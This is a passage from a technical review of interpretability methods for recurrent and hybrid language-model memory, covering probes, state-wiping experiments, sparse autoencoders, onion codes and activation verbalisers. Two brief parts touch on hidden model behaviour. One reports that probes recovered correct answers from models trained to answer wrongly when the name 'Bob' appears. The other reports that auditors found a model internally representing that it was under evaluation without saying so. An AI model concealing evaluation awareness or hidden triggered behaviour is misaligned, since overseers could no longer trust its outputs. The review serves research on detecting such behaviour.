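A researcher can flatten the matrix into a list and train an ordinary probe on it. In the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, each head's matrix has 128 × 128 entries, so the probe needs 16,384 weights per head. The head itself reads the matrix S in a much more restricted way. Applying one query q and taking a weighted sum of the output, with weights u, gives uᵀ S q, which involves only 256 weights. An unrestricted probe may combine entries in a way that the head would need up to 128 queries to reproduce, so it can decode information that the head has no practical way to read. Restricting the probe to the form uᵀ S q avoids this.

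Flattening can also hide a property that the head stores consistently. Suppose the head always stores "plural" as the same value vector but uses a different key vector for each noun. If the key vectors for "keys" and "boys" are at right angles, the two additions to the flattened state are also at right angles, even though they share a value vector. No single direction in the flattened state then represents "plural".

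### Which memory to examine in a hybrid model

In a hybrid model, the information may be in the attention store instead of the recurrent state. The best guide to where to look is the study in which Afendulev and colleagues kept one of the two and wiped the other. They used four tasks: looking up a word in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, giving the item at a certain position in a list, answering in a requested language, and answering in the style of a character such as a pirate. They scored the answers as follows, with another language model judging the style:

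| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | Recurrent only | Attention only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | Recurrent only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| List position | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Language | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Persona | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Exact retrieval survived only in the attention store, even with shorter dictionaries and lists. Language and persona survived mainly in the recurrent state. In a further test on Qwen3.5-4B, keeping the recurrent state in only the lower half of the recurrent layers was not enough to preserve these behaviours, so a search should include the upper layers.

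The swap experiment described earlier avoids the mismatch that wiping a store creates, and it gave the same division between facts and language in both models.

The division is less clear in the larger Falcon models. In the 34-billion-parameter version, the recurrent state alone gave the right language 41 per cent of the time and the attention store alone 25 per cent. Persona survived better in the attention store, and the swap produced the expected combination only about 72 per cent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-Linear-48B behaved much more like the small models. Falcon-H1 runs attention and recurrence side by side in each block, while Qwen3.5 alternates between them, but the small models gave similar results, which suggests that this difference isn't the whole explanation.

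Afendulev and colleagues stress that they measured how each store affects the model's behaviour, not everything it contains. They asked Qwen3.5-9B which language it was supposed to answer in. With only the attention store, the model correctly named the language in English 90 per cent of the time but almost never answered in that language. The attention store therefore contained the information, but the model didn't act on it. With only the recurrent state, the model gave the name in the requested language 95 per cent of the time.

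The recurrent state also contains some information about individual words. Using only this state, the smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, recognised 98 per cent of words from a list and falsely recognised 10 per cent of unrelated words. The false recognition rate rose to 87 per cent for words related to the list, like "sleep" in the earlier example. The model also falsely recognised 32 per cent of compounds such as "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and "moonlight", compared with 18 and 5 per cent when the list contained only one of the two parts. The state seems to keep traces of word parts without reliably recording which parts belonged together.

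Anyone repeating these experiments needs to check that the model receives the restored state. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when the text that follows arrives one token at a time. If the text arrives in one block, the software starts from an empty state without warning, and a researcher could conclude that the state holds nothing. Afendulev and colleagues compared the outputs a model produced from the restored state with those it produced from an empty one. In one model, the largest difference was exactly zero until they fed in the tokens one at a time, which raised it to 12.1.

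### Whether a matrix state can hold exact facts

A matrix can store exact facts, despite the zero scores for retrieval. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained small models to read random key–value pairs and return the value for a given key. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, the models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, largely regardless of how many parameters they had. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained a single layer with a state as large as that of one layer in their language models. Given 4,096 pairs, a DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442.

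Ordinary training on text didn't reliably produce the same skill. In models with about 340 million parameters, the recurrent ones did almost as well as the attention model on most tokens but clearly worse on rare word pairs that had already appeared in the text. Tokens in these pairs made up only 1.7 per cent of the sample, so ordinary training does little to encourage exact recall. Training on repeated sentences, with more weight on tokens that benefit from a long context, narrowed the gap without enlarging the state.

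In a hybrid model, the attention layers can do the retrieval, so training puts even less pressure on the recurrent layers to learn it. This would explain the zero scores even if the recurrent layers had enough memory, but nobody has tested it by training the models in that study differently.

### Making stored pairs readable

When a model does store exact pairs, its own weights can be used to read them without training a probe. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) studied a simplified one-layer Mamba that had learned to recall pairs such as "A 6, B 3, C 7". Its state looked random, but multiplying it by the model's output weights on one side and its query weights on the other produced a table with one row and one column per vocabulary token. The largest entries marked the pairs in the text.

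Without compression, the model could give every token its own dimension and store the table directly:

H = Σ vₙ kₙᵀ

Each vₙ and kₙ would then be a list of zeros with a single 1. This takes V × V numbers for a vocabulary of V tokens, so the model instead maps tokens to shorter vectors with two matrices, E for values and F for keys:

H′ = Σ (E vₙ)(F kₙ)ᵀ = E H Fᵀ

Many short vectors can be almost at right angles to each other, so EᵀE and FᵀF are close to identity matrices, and Eᵀ H′ F is close to H. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, which stores items at compressed addresses. The model's trained weights can be a rotated version of this solution, so the researchers project with those weights instead of E and F as written here.

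Removing the short convolution made recall fail completely. The convolution combines the current token with the previous one, so the layer can store "6" as the value for "A".

The compression also leads to a formula for how often recall succeeds:

p ≈ Φ(√(N D / (n + N)) − √(2 ln V))

N and D are the lengths of the compressed key and value vectors, n is the number of stored pairs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With N and D both 64 and a vocabulary of 1,024, the formula gives about 90 per cent for 100 pairs and 59 per cent for 200. Trained simplified models matched it closely, and full Mamba layers followed the same curve after one constant was adjusted.

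The projection needs no labels and produces named results, but so far it has worked only on an artificial task with a linear model. In a deep language model, a head's keys and values come from processed activations rather than directly from tokens, so projecting its state onto the vocabulary may give a much less readable table.

### What Mamba loses from ordinary text

Ordinary text has no known table of pairs to compare the state with, but the decoders that Hossain and colleagues trained to rebuild text from Mamba's state don't need one. They are autoencoders because they compress a text and rebuild it, but they don't divide the state into parts as the sparse autoencoders described below do.

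Besides numbers, Mamba lost mathematical text and names of organisations at unusually high rates. It also lost more from tweets in African American Vernacular English than from matched versions in standard American English. It lost words near the start of a passage up to six times as often as those near the end. Larger models generally retained more, though the 790-million-parameter model did better than the 1.4-billion-parameter model at lengths of 64 and 256 tokens.

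The difference between dialects matters to anyone using such a model, but as with the numbers, part of it may come from the decoder rather than the state.

### Tools carried over from transformers

Researchers had already tried several transformer tools on recurrent language models before they turned to the matrices. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tested three on Mamba and RWKV. Two of them take the residual stream, the vector passed between layers, as input, and they worked much as they do in transformers. The first, the tuned lens, trains a linear map from each layer to the model's final prediction. The second uses probes to recover correct answers from models trained to answer wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes trained on prompts without "Bob" still recovered the correct answers when the name appeared.

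The third tool, steering, adds the average difference between two sets of activations to change the model's behaviour. It had moderate effects at best. In Mamba it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer, and it barely affected some behaviours in either model.

Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state itself. They subtracted an RWKV model's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French" and added half the difference to the state just before the model answered. The model then wrote its story about dogs in French. This fits the later finding that hybrid models take the output language from the recurrent state. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes what the model writes to its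 state.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a more recent import. An SAE learns a dictionary of vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation vector x from a few of them:

x ≈ Σ aᵢ dᵢ

Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides while keeping most of the coefficients aᵢ at zero. Unlike principal components, the dictionary items need not be at right angles to each other, and there can be more of them than numbers in x. A researcher can then read the texts that activate an item and try to work out what it represents.

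In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to compare a small Mamba with Pythia, a small transformer. For each of Mamba's 12,288 items, they looked for the Pythia item active on the most similar set of tokens in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They called 99.98 per cent of Mamba's items "aligned".

This figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The overlap between two items is the number of tokens that activate both divided by the number that activate at least one. An item counted as aligned if its overlap was above 0.35, a threshold Nagaraj and colleagues chose after seeing the range of scores. The highest overlap for any item was 0.41. They left a comparison with random pairs to future work, but two unrelated items that were each active on 55 per cent of tokens would overlap by 0.38 and count as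 aligned. The conclusion may still be right, because an earlier correlation-based comparison that they cite also found broad agreement between the two kinds of model. But both SAEs read the residual stream, so the result provides little evidence about what the recurrent state retains.

### Dictionary items shaped like a write

Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, applied an SAE to the matrix state itself. Each dictionary item is a rank-one matrix vᵢ wᵢᵀ, the same shape as a Gated DeltaNet write. For a 128 × 128 state, this takes 256 numbers per item instead of 16,384. Training minimises

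‖x − Σ aᵢ vec(vᵢ wᵢᵀ)‖² + λ L_dead

Here vec flattens a matrix into a vector, and x is the flattened state after subtracting the average state. The sum includes only the items with the largest coefficients (32 in the main experiments). The term L_dead makes unused items more likely to become active.

Young trained dictionaries of 2,048 items on single heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using 5,000 web texts. In layer 9, one item was active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and another at pieces of names that the text had just introduced.

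To test whether an item can do the job of a real write, Young stopped the model at a token where the item was active, removed the head's own write, inserted the item scaled by its coefficient and let the model continue. Two controls deleted the write or replaced it with a random item. The table shows how far the model's final predictions moved from those of the unmodified model, measured by the median KL divergence, where 0 means no change:

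| Layer | Item inserted | Write deleted | Random item inserted | Item better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Inserting the item was better than deletion at 92.4 per cent of the 4,851 positions. The items clearly capture something that the model uses, but beating deletion is a weak test. By the medians, the item undid 63 per cent of the damage from deletion in layer 9 and less than 30 per cent in layers 1 and 17. It is also unclear how much a single write matters. Deleting every write that coincided with one large class of items raised the prediction loss by only 0.005 bits per token, which is hard to reconcile with a median shift of 1.09 from one deletion.

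The rank-one shape wasn't necessary for this result. Young also trained an ordinary SAE on the flattened state, took the SVD of its reconstruction and inserted only the strongest pair of directions. In layer 9 this was better than deletion 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent for WriteSAE. In Mamba-2, WriteSAE did better, with 82.9 per cent against 76.3 per cent.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

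The update rule also suggests how adding a small amount ε of an item to the state should change the score of a later token:

change in score ≈ ε · G · (wᵢ · q) · (vᵢ · e)

G is the product of the forget gates since the edit, q is the later query, and e is the vector the model uses to score the token. The edit therefore matters only if the memory survives, a later query matches its key part, and its value part points towards the token. The formula leaves out later writes to overlapping keys and processing in the layers above.

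Young reports that the formula explains 98 per cent of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.98). But in the detailed derivation, Young fitted G to those changes, separately for each combination of text, item and token, instead of simply using the product of the gates. The 0.98 therefore mainly confirms the form of the relationship and does not test predictions made in advance. It is also the result for the tokens with the largest changes, and R² was about 0.05 for the fiftieth-ranked token. When Young used the formula to choose new edits at single positions, the score moved in the predicted direction 84.6 per cent of the time, but the predicted sizes were almost useless (R² slightly below zero).

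Larger edits changed what the model wrote. Young chose tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th and wrote each token's direction into the state at three consecutive positions, with three times the strength of a normal write. The chosen token then appeared in all 300 continuations, compared with a third without the edit. Tokens ranked 17,000th or lower never appeared. This shows that the state can control what the model writes, but such strong edits provide little evidence about what the model normally stores there.

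### Where WriteSAE fails

Young ran the replacement test on only one head of Qwen3.5-4B, where inserting an item was better than deletion 48 per cent of the time, about chance. The SAE for that head still had a lower reconstruction error than the one for the smaller model, so an SAE can apparently rebuild a state well without learning items that can replace individual writes. In another layer of the same model, Young strengthened the ten items in each head most closely linked to the ends of sentences, which reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. The failure may therefore not apply to every head, although a similar attempt with items for proper nouns had no effect.

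The replacement test's success rate also varied between designs, from 88.1 per cent in a larger test on Mamba-2 to 48.3 per cent in DeltaNet and 45.3 per cent in RWKV-7. DeltaNet's rate was low even though a few of its items matched the model's own writes almost perfectly. Young's explanation is that DeltaNet has no gate, so old writes accumulate and the SAE learns their average direction instead of the latest write. Young attributes the looser match between items and writes in Mamba-2 to a "diagonal" write. This is doubtful, because Yang and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both describe Mamba-2's write as the same kind of key–value product that Gated DeltaNet uses.

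Most of the dictionary also went unused. In the main layer-9 head, only 316 of the 2,048 items were ever active on the validation texts. A different way of enforcing sparsity left only 16 items unused, but about 1,142 were active at once, so it no longer described a state with a few items.

When Young retrained the SAE from different random starting weights, fewer than 1 per cent of the items had a close match in the other runs. The number of items resembling real writes varied by only 4 to 12 per cent. The item for list punctuation therefore reflects how one training run happened to divide up the state, and another run would probably divide it differently.

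## When a memory is not a fixed direction

Linear probes and the SVD both suit a network that always stores a property along the same direction. Other networks may store several items along one direction at different magnitudes, move an item to a new direction at every step, or follow a different linear rule depending on which inputs were large. Standard linear analysis can then give poor results even though the network stores and uses the information.

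### Several items along one direction

Suppose a network has to remember two letters in order, and each letter is A or B. It represents A as 1 and B as 0, and stores the second letter at 0.4 times the size of the first:

state = first + 0.4 × second

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| BB | 0 |
| BA | 0.4 |
| AB | 1 |
| AA | 1.4 |

The four states differ, so each one still determines both letters. A linear probe can identify the first letter by checking whether the state is above 0.7. No threshold works for the second letter, which goes B, A, B, A as the state increases, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four sequences right. To read the second letter, one has to identify the first and subtract its contribution, which leaves either 0 or 0.4, and a threshold can separate those two values.

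In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and then repeat them. They found a code of this kind in the GRUs, which they call an onion representation because the network has to peel off each item to reach the next.

Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they replaced part of a GRU's final state with the same part of its state for another sequence, then checked whether the GRU output the intended mixture of the two sequences. They chose the subspaces by training them to make these swaps work as well as possible. They also tried subspaces that each held a pair of neighbouring tokens. Neither kind of subspace worked on the smallest networks.

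The update gates suggested why. In a network with 1,024 units, the gates of different units closed sharply at different positions, which gave each position its own units. In a network with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the state at a smaller size than the one before. Csordás and colleagues therefore designed an edit that replaces the token at position j:

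h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (x_new − x_old)

sⱼ = g ⊙ γʲ + βj + b

Each token has one learned vector x, which is the same at every position. Only the scale sⱼ depends on the position, through the learned vectors g, γ, β and b. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Number of units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The GRU itself | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapping subspaces for single tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
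| Swapping subspaces for pairs | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion edit | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 31 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Probe that peels off one token at a time | 92 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A non-linear probe that predicted all the tokens at once did little better than the linear one, reaching 4 per cent accuracy at 64 units. These scores must count whole sequences, since guessing a single token out of 30 would be right 3 per cent of the time. The two-letter example predicts that the linear probe should recover the first token, but these scores don't show whether it did.

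The onion edit also works on the largest networks, which do have separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit's formula can approximate these networks' gates by giving each unit its own rate of decay. A successful onion edit is therefore weak evidence of an onion code unless the subspace swaps fail.

To check whether the swaps had failed only because they don't work on small networks, Csordás and colleagues trained GRUs that did not receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence. In these GRUs, at 64 units, swapping subspaces for pairs worked 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe scored 89 per cent.

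This control also helps explain where the code comes from. Csordás and colleagues point out that separate directions for every token at every position would require nearly 300 directions in a 64-dimensional state, whereas an onion code needs only 30. But the 64-unit networks without feedback repeated the sequences perfectly, so lack of space can't be the whole reason. Feedback matters because it identifies the token to subtract next.

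In a state-gradient analysis, a pure onion code would give the same state directions at every delay, with different singular values. As described earlier, when two words push the state along the same direction, only their sum remains. That sum is enough to recover both tokens if they come from a small set and are stored at sufficiently different sizes. When a linear probe finds one item in a sequence but misses its neighbours, a researcher should therefore try a probe that decodes the items from largest to smallest, subtracting each one before decoding the next.

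### A code that shrinks and turns

In language, unlike in sequences of random tokens, each item limits what can follow. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) looked for the onion code in an LSTM that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. They measured how each phoneme changed the combined hidden and cell states.

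The changes became smaller at later positions, as in an onion code, but they also rotated. The same phoneme changed the state in similar directions at neighbouring positions and in nearly perpendicular directions at distant ones. Since the surrounding phonemes could have caused the rotation, Momeni and colleagues tested a "spiral" edit, which shrinks a phoneme's vector and rotates it by a fixed amount per position, whatever the context.

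When the edit had to turn a real word into a made-up one, the spiral version succeeded 72 per cent of the time, the onion version 63 per cent, and swapping subspaces at most 17 per cent. The spiral version's advantage appeared mainly from the fourth position onwards, where shrinking alone leaves little difference between positions.

The evidence for rotation is good but incomplete. Adding rotation to a formula that only shrinks the vector raised accuracy from 64 to 72 per cent, but adding it to the original onion formula lowered accuracy from 65 to 62 per cent. Edits were also less likely to work when they produced un-English sounds. Excluding targets with three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words raised the spiral's accuracy to 87 per cent. Some edits may therefore have failed because of the sound patterns the network learned from English, not because of how it stores position.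 Momeni and colleagues studied only one trained network.

### Items that move at every step

A network can also move an item between subspaces without shrinking it. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann, 2023) describes a state divided into subspaces called variable memories, each holding one item. At every step, the recurrent weights copy the contents of each subspace into the one before it. The last subspace receives a new value computed from all the others.

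The simplest case is a shift register, a row of slots that pass their contents along. Suppose a network with three slots has to read three items, P, Q and R, and repeat them over and over. New items enter slot 3, which also provides the output, and the contents of slot 1 return to slot 3:

| Step | Input | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | | | P | |
| 2 | Q | | P | Q | |
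| 3 | R | P | Q | R | |
| 4 | none | Q | R | P | P |
| 5 | none | R | P | Q | Q |
| 6 | none | P | Q | R | R |

Let each item be +1 or −1 at random. A probe trained at step 3 to decode P reads slot 1 and is always right. At step 4, slot 1 contains Q, so the same probe is right only half the time. It works again at step 6, when P is back in slot 1. In the table of probes tested across time, this code would appear as stripes three steps apart. A single linear probe trained on steps 3 to 5 together could be right at most 75 per cent of the time, by taking a majority vote of the slots, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the memory of P was weak.

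State gradients work better, because an item's slot depends only on how long ago it arrived. The singular value is 1 at every delay, and the state direction u shows which slot the item has reached. Treating u from one delay as the item's permanent location would be a mistake. Fixed-point analysis would correctly show that nothing fades, because all three eigenvalues have magnitude 1, but each eigenvector mixes all three slots.

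To find the slots without labels, Karuvally and colleagues start from the output weights, which show where the network reads the last slot. Call that subspace Ψₛ and the recurrent weight matrix W. Multiplying by W shows where the slot's contents go next:

Ψₛ₋₁ = W Ψₛ, Ψₛ₋₂ = W Ψₛ₋₁, and so on

The slot coordinates also exclude components along eigenvectors that fade. For a network that had learned to repeat its inputs, the raw state showed no obvious pattern, but the slot coordinates showed the inputs moving from slot to slot.

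Karuvally and colleagues trained networks with 64 or 128 units on four such tasks. When the recurrent matrix had the predicted rank, the angles of its eigenvalues differed from the predicted angles by about 0.01 radians or less on average. Matching eigenvalues are only indirect evidence, because very different matrices can share them. The slots are harder to recover, because small numerical errors can hide them even when the eigenvalues match.

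The theory also assumes that the network has enough dimensions for all its memory slots. The repetition task needs exactly 64. Networks with 64 units reached 97 per cent accuracy on it without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), but their matrices did not have the predicted rank. Karuvally and colleagues conclude that these networks packed the items together in a way the theory doesn't cover.

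Later work describes similar movement as waves. *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) compares a state that carries waves to a stack onto which the network pushes its inputs. In *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2024) propose waves as an alternative to storing memories in fixed locations. When a code moves at a steady pace, researchers can group states by the time since the input arrived and train a separate probe for each group.

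### A network that switches between linear rules

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, has published a collection of very small networks as test cases for interpretability. One recurrent network in ARC's *AlgZoo* reads ten random numbers and reports the position of the second-largest. It has 16 units and 432 parameters, and it is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Its update is:

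hₜ = ReLU(W hₜ₋₁ + w xₜ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it follows one linear rule as long as the same units stay above zero.

ARC's researchers worked out what five units do from their weights. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 approximately follow these rules, with almost no influence from the other units:

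new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

The sum of the two units is the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers were negative. When x arrives, unit 2 takes over the old maximum and unit 4 records how far x exceeds it. Three more units build on this pair. After the numbers 1, 3 and 2, the idealised values are:

| Unit | What it computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
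| 2 | Largest number before the newest | 3 |
| 4 | Amount by which the newest number exceeds that | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the newest | 1 |
| 6 | The same, leaving out the number one step back | 0 |
| 1 | The same, leaving out the number two steps back | 1 |

Units 6 and 1 compute what ARC calls leave-one-out maxima. If leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second-largest. Here unit 6 is lower than unit 7, so the number one step back, 3, was the largest. Adding the newest number back to unit 6 gives 0 + 2 = 2, the second-largest.

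ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99 per cent accurate. That network needs 22 units and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't follow the same design unit for unit.

An averaged gradient would describe this memory badly. In any one sequence, the running maximum depends on only one of the ten numbers. Each number is the largest about a tenth of the time, so each has an average gradient of about 0.1. The network would seem to store a little of every number, although the two units hold one number exactly. Averaging squared gradients gives the same even spread. A linear probe trained to predict the maximum would easily find it in the sum of units 2 and 4.

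The remedy is to sort sequences by which units are above zero at each step and analyse each group separately. Martin Keane, who worked on the problem in comments on ARC's post, did something close to this. Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100 per cent, and found that the pattern of active units was then quite stable. This gave a separate linear map for each pair of positions. With the cases separated, the SVD worked well. When the largest number came first, three singular directions explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in the outputs. When the second-largest came first, one direction explained 87 to 93 per cent.

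Keane also found that the state spirals over time, with its angle indicating position, and that a smaller shift distinguishes the position of the largest number from that of the second-largest. Another commenter on ARC's post modelled the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 using the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest arrived. The model explained 99 per cent of the variation overall and about 95 per cent in some subsets.

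ARC still doesn't count the network as understood. It requires an explanation that can be used to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, at least as precisely as running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes how outperforming such sampling became the organisation's central goal in 2025. For a ten-parameter network that compares two numbers, ARC's analysis predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

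ARC has read clear rules from only five of the 16 units in the 432-parameter network. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and they can't be ignored, because Keane found that disabling almost any unit badly hurt accuracy. The errors in the approximate rules grow as the units become more complex. When Keane described the spiral, ARC's researchers asked for an accuracy estimate based on correlations deduced from the weights, not just observed in the states.

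That standard is stricter than most questions about memory require. Someone can establish that units 2 and 4 hold the running maximum without predicting how often the network will be right. But the standard shows how incomplete the account is, since the five units alone don't explain why accuracy is 95 per cent rather than 80.

### What remains of the linear assumption

The GRUs' onion code is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form, that some properties have their own direction, is almost impossible to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying that the property wasn't one of the "some". They propose testing one claim at a time, specifying the network, the place in it, the property and the data. The claim should also specify whether the network uses the property or it is merely decodable.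 For example, the claim that the final state holds each token in its own subspace is true of the GRUs with 1,024 units but false of those with 64 on the same task.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes between representing features linearly and accessing them linearly. The two-letter code represents the letters linearly, because its state is a weighted sum of them, but they can't be accessed linearly.

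Sometimes a memory can seem to have no fixed direction because of how the researcher labelled it. Lee and colleagues describe a language model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white scored only 62 to 75 per cent, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move scored 99 per cent. Likewise, the shift register has no fixed direction for "the first item", but it always holds "the next item to repeat" in slot 1. A researcher should therefore try labels defined relative to the current step before concluding that a memory is non-linear.

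More flexible methods can succeed whether or not a network has learned the task, in which case we learn little from them about how the network works. In one experiment in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), non-linear maps between a hypothesis and a network's activations gave near-perfect results throughout training, while the results of linear maps followed the network's performance more closely. The onion and spiral edits are safer because their formulas allow only particular kinds of change with position, so they can fail. For example, the onion edit worked only 41 per cent of the time on the 64-unit GRUs without feedback.

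Directions are still a sensible first hypothesis, since the larger GRUs do use them. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large language models might also use onion codes, because these models must represent many features with comparatively few numbers, but did not test this. An onion code suits a network that recalls items in order or in reverse, but it would be much less useful to a language model, which might need any earlier word next.

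## Naming and testing a direction found without labels

A method that uses no labels finds a direction before anyone has to name it. Researchers still need human concepts, such as "plural" or "about the law", to name the direction. But they can try several names and may conclude that none fits, whereas training a probe tests only the concept chosen at the start.

### From a vector to a name

The usual first step is to run the network over a large text, compute each state's position along the direction, and read the passages at both ends of the scale. Both ends matter because a direction may contrast two things, such as quoted speech and legal prose. If the direction represents a memory, the reader needs the preceding text as well as the current word, since the words that caused the state may be much earlier. It also helps to sample passages from the middle of the scale. For example, if the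 top twenty passages are about court cases but football reports with long sentences come just below them, the direction may track sentence length rather than law.

Pairs of inputs that differ in one respect can test such a guess. For "plural", a researcher feeds in "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the network's positions along the direction after "cabinet". A difference could come from the final "s" in "keys", so the researcher also tests pairs such as "child" and "children". If the direction represents plural, these pairs should shift the position about as far, and pairs that differ only in tense should shift it much less.

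If a probe for the property already exists, its weights offer another comparison, though cosine similarity can mislead here. Suppose plural subjects raise unit 1 and leave unit 2 alone, and that the two units, each with variance 1, otherwise vary together with a correlation of 0.9. Grammatical number then moves the state along (1, 0). The best linear classifier has weights proportional to

w = C⁻¹ (μ_plural − μ_singular)

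where C is the covariance of the states within each class and the μ's are the class averages. This gives (1, −0.9), because subtracting unit 2 cancels the variation that the units share. The cosine similarity between w and (1, 0) is only 0.74, although both vectors belong to the same property. Multiplying w by C recovers the direction (1, 0), so C w is the better vector to compare with an unlabelled direction.

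A language model can do much of the reading. It receives passages with high and low positions along the direction and writes a description of the direction. A second model uses the description to predict the positions of new passages, often as whole numbers from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true positions. The company Goodfire has produced automated descriptions that predict the behaviour of individual neurons in transformers, as testingthewaters (2026) reports in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

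A name's score depends on the test passages. If every passage is either a contract or a football report, the names "legal documents" and "formal writing" will score equally well. The test set should therefore include passages that fit only one of the names, such as a formal letter about football. The closest example for recurrent states is WriteSAE, whose items Young interpreted from the texts where they were active.

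### Translating states into text

Other tools turn an activation directly into sentences, without a list of passages. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the language model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a description. The other, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces ‖h − ĥ‖² without labels, so the description has to carry the information needed to rebuild h. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model internally represented that it was under evaluation but its output did not mention it.

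*Activation Oracles* (2025) uses more supervision, training models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. Training one for Qwen3-8B took only 10 hours on a single high-end chip.

The best evidence that such descriptions contain real information comes from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. They gave the model either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The activations therefore held information that the model could not report when asked directly.

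All the scores rose during the first 100 training rounds. With further training, the scores for historical period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer fell, even as ĥ kept getting closer to h. Bazzani and Mossing point out that a verbaliser could meet its training objective by just repeating the original text. They made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague.

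Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct description, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim in a description separately.

Oracles have related problems. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may rebuild the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), fine-tuned oracles can also develop blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept may be present even if an oracle doesn't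 mention it.

Rebuilding the earlier text is less of a fault when studying memory, since the researcher wants to know what the state has kept of that text. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes rebuilding an explicit step, in which one model rebuilds the text for a person to inspect and a separate model answers questions about the rebuilt text. This method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and up to 9.3 points more of the details than the strongest earlier method.

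A decoder can supply information that the state has lost, as may have happened with the decoders for Mamba. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of the model it describes shares that model's learned predictions about text, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that it doesn't separate those predictions from what the state contains. A useful check, from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), is to keep the list of candidate concepts fixed, swap in a different state and see whether the ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same, it came from the decoder rather than the state.

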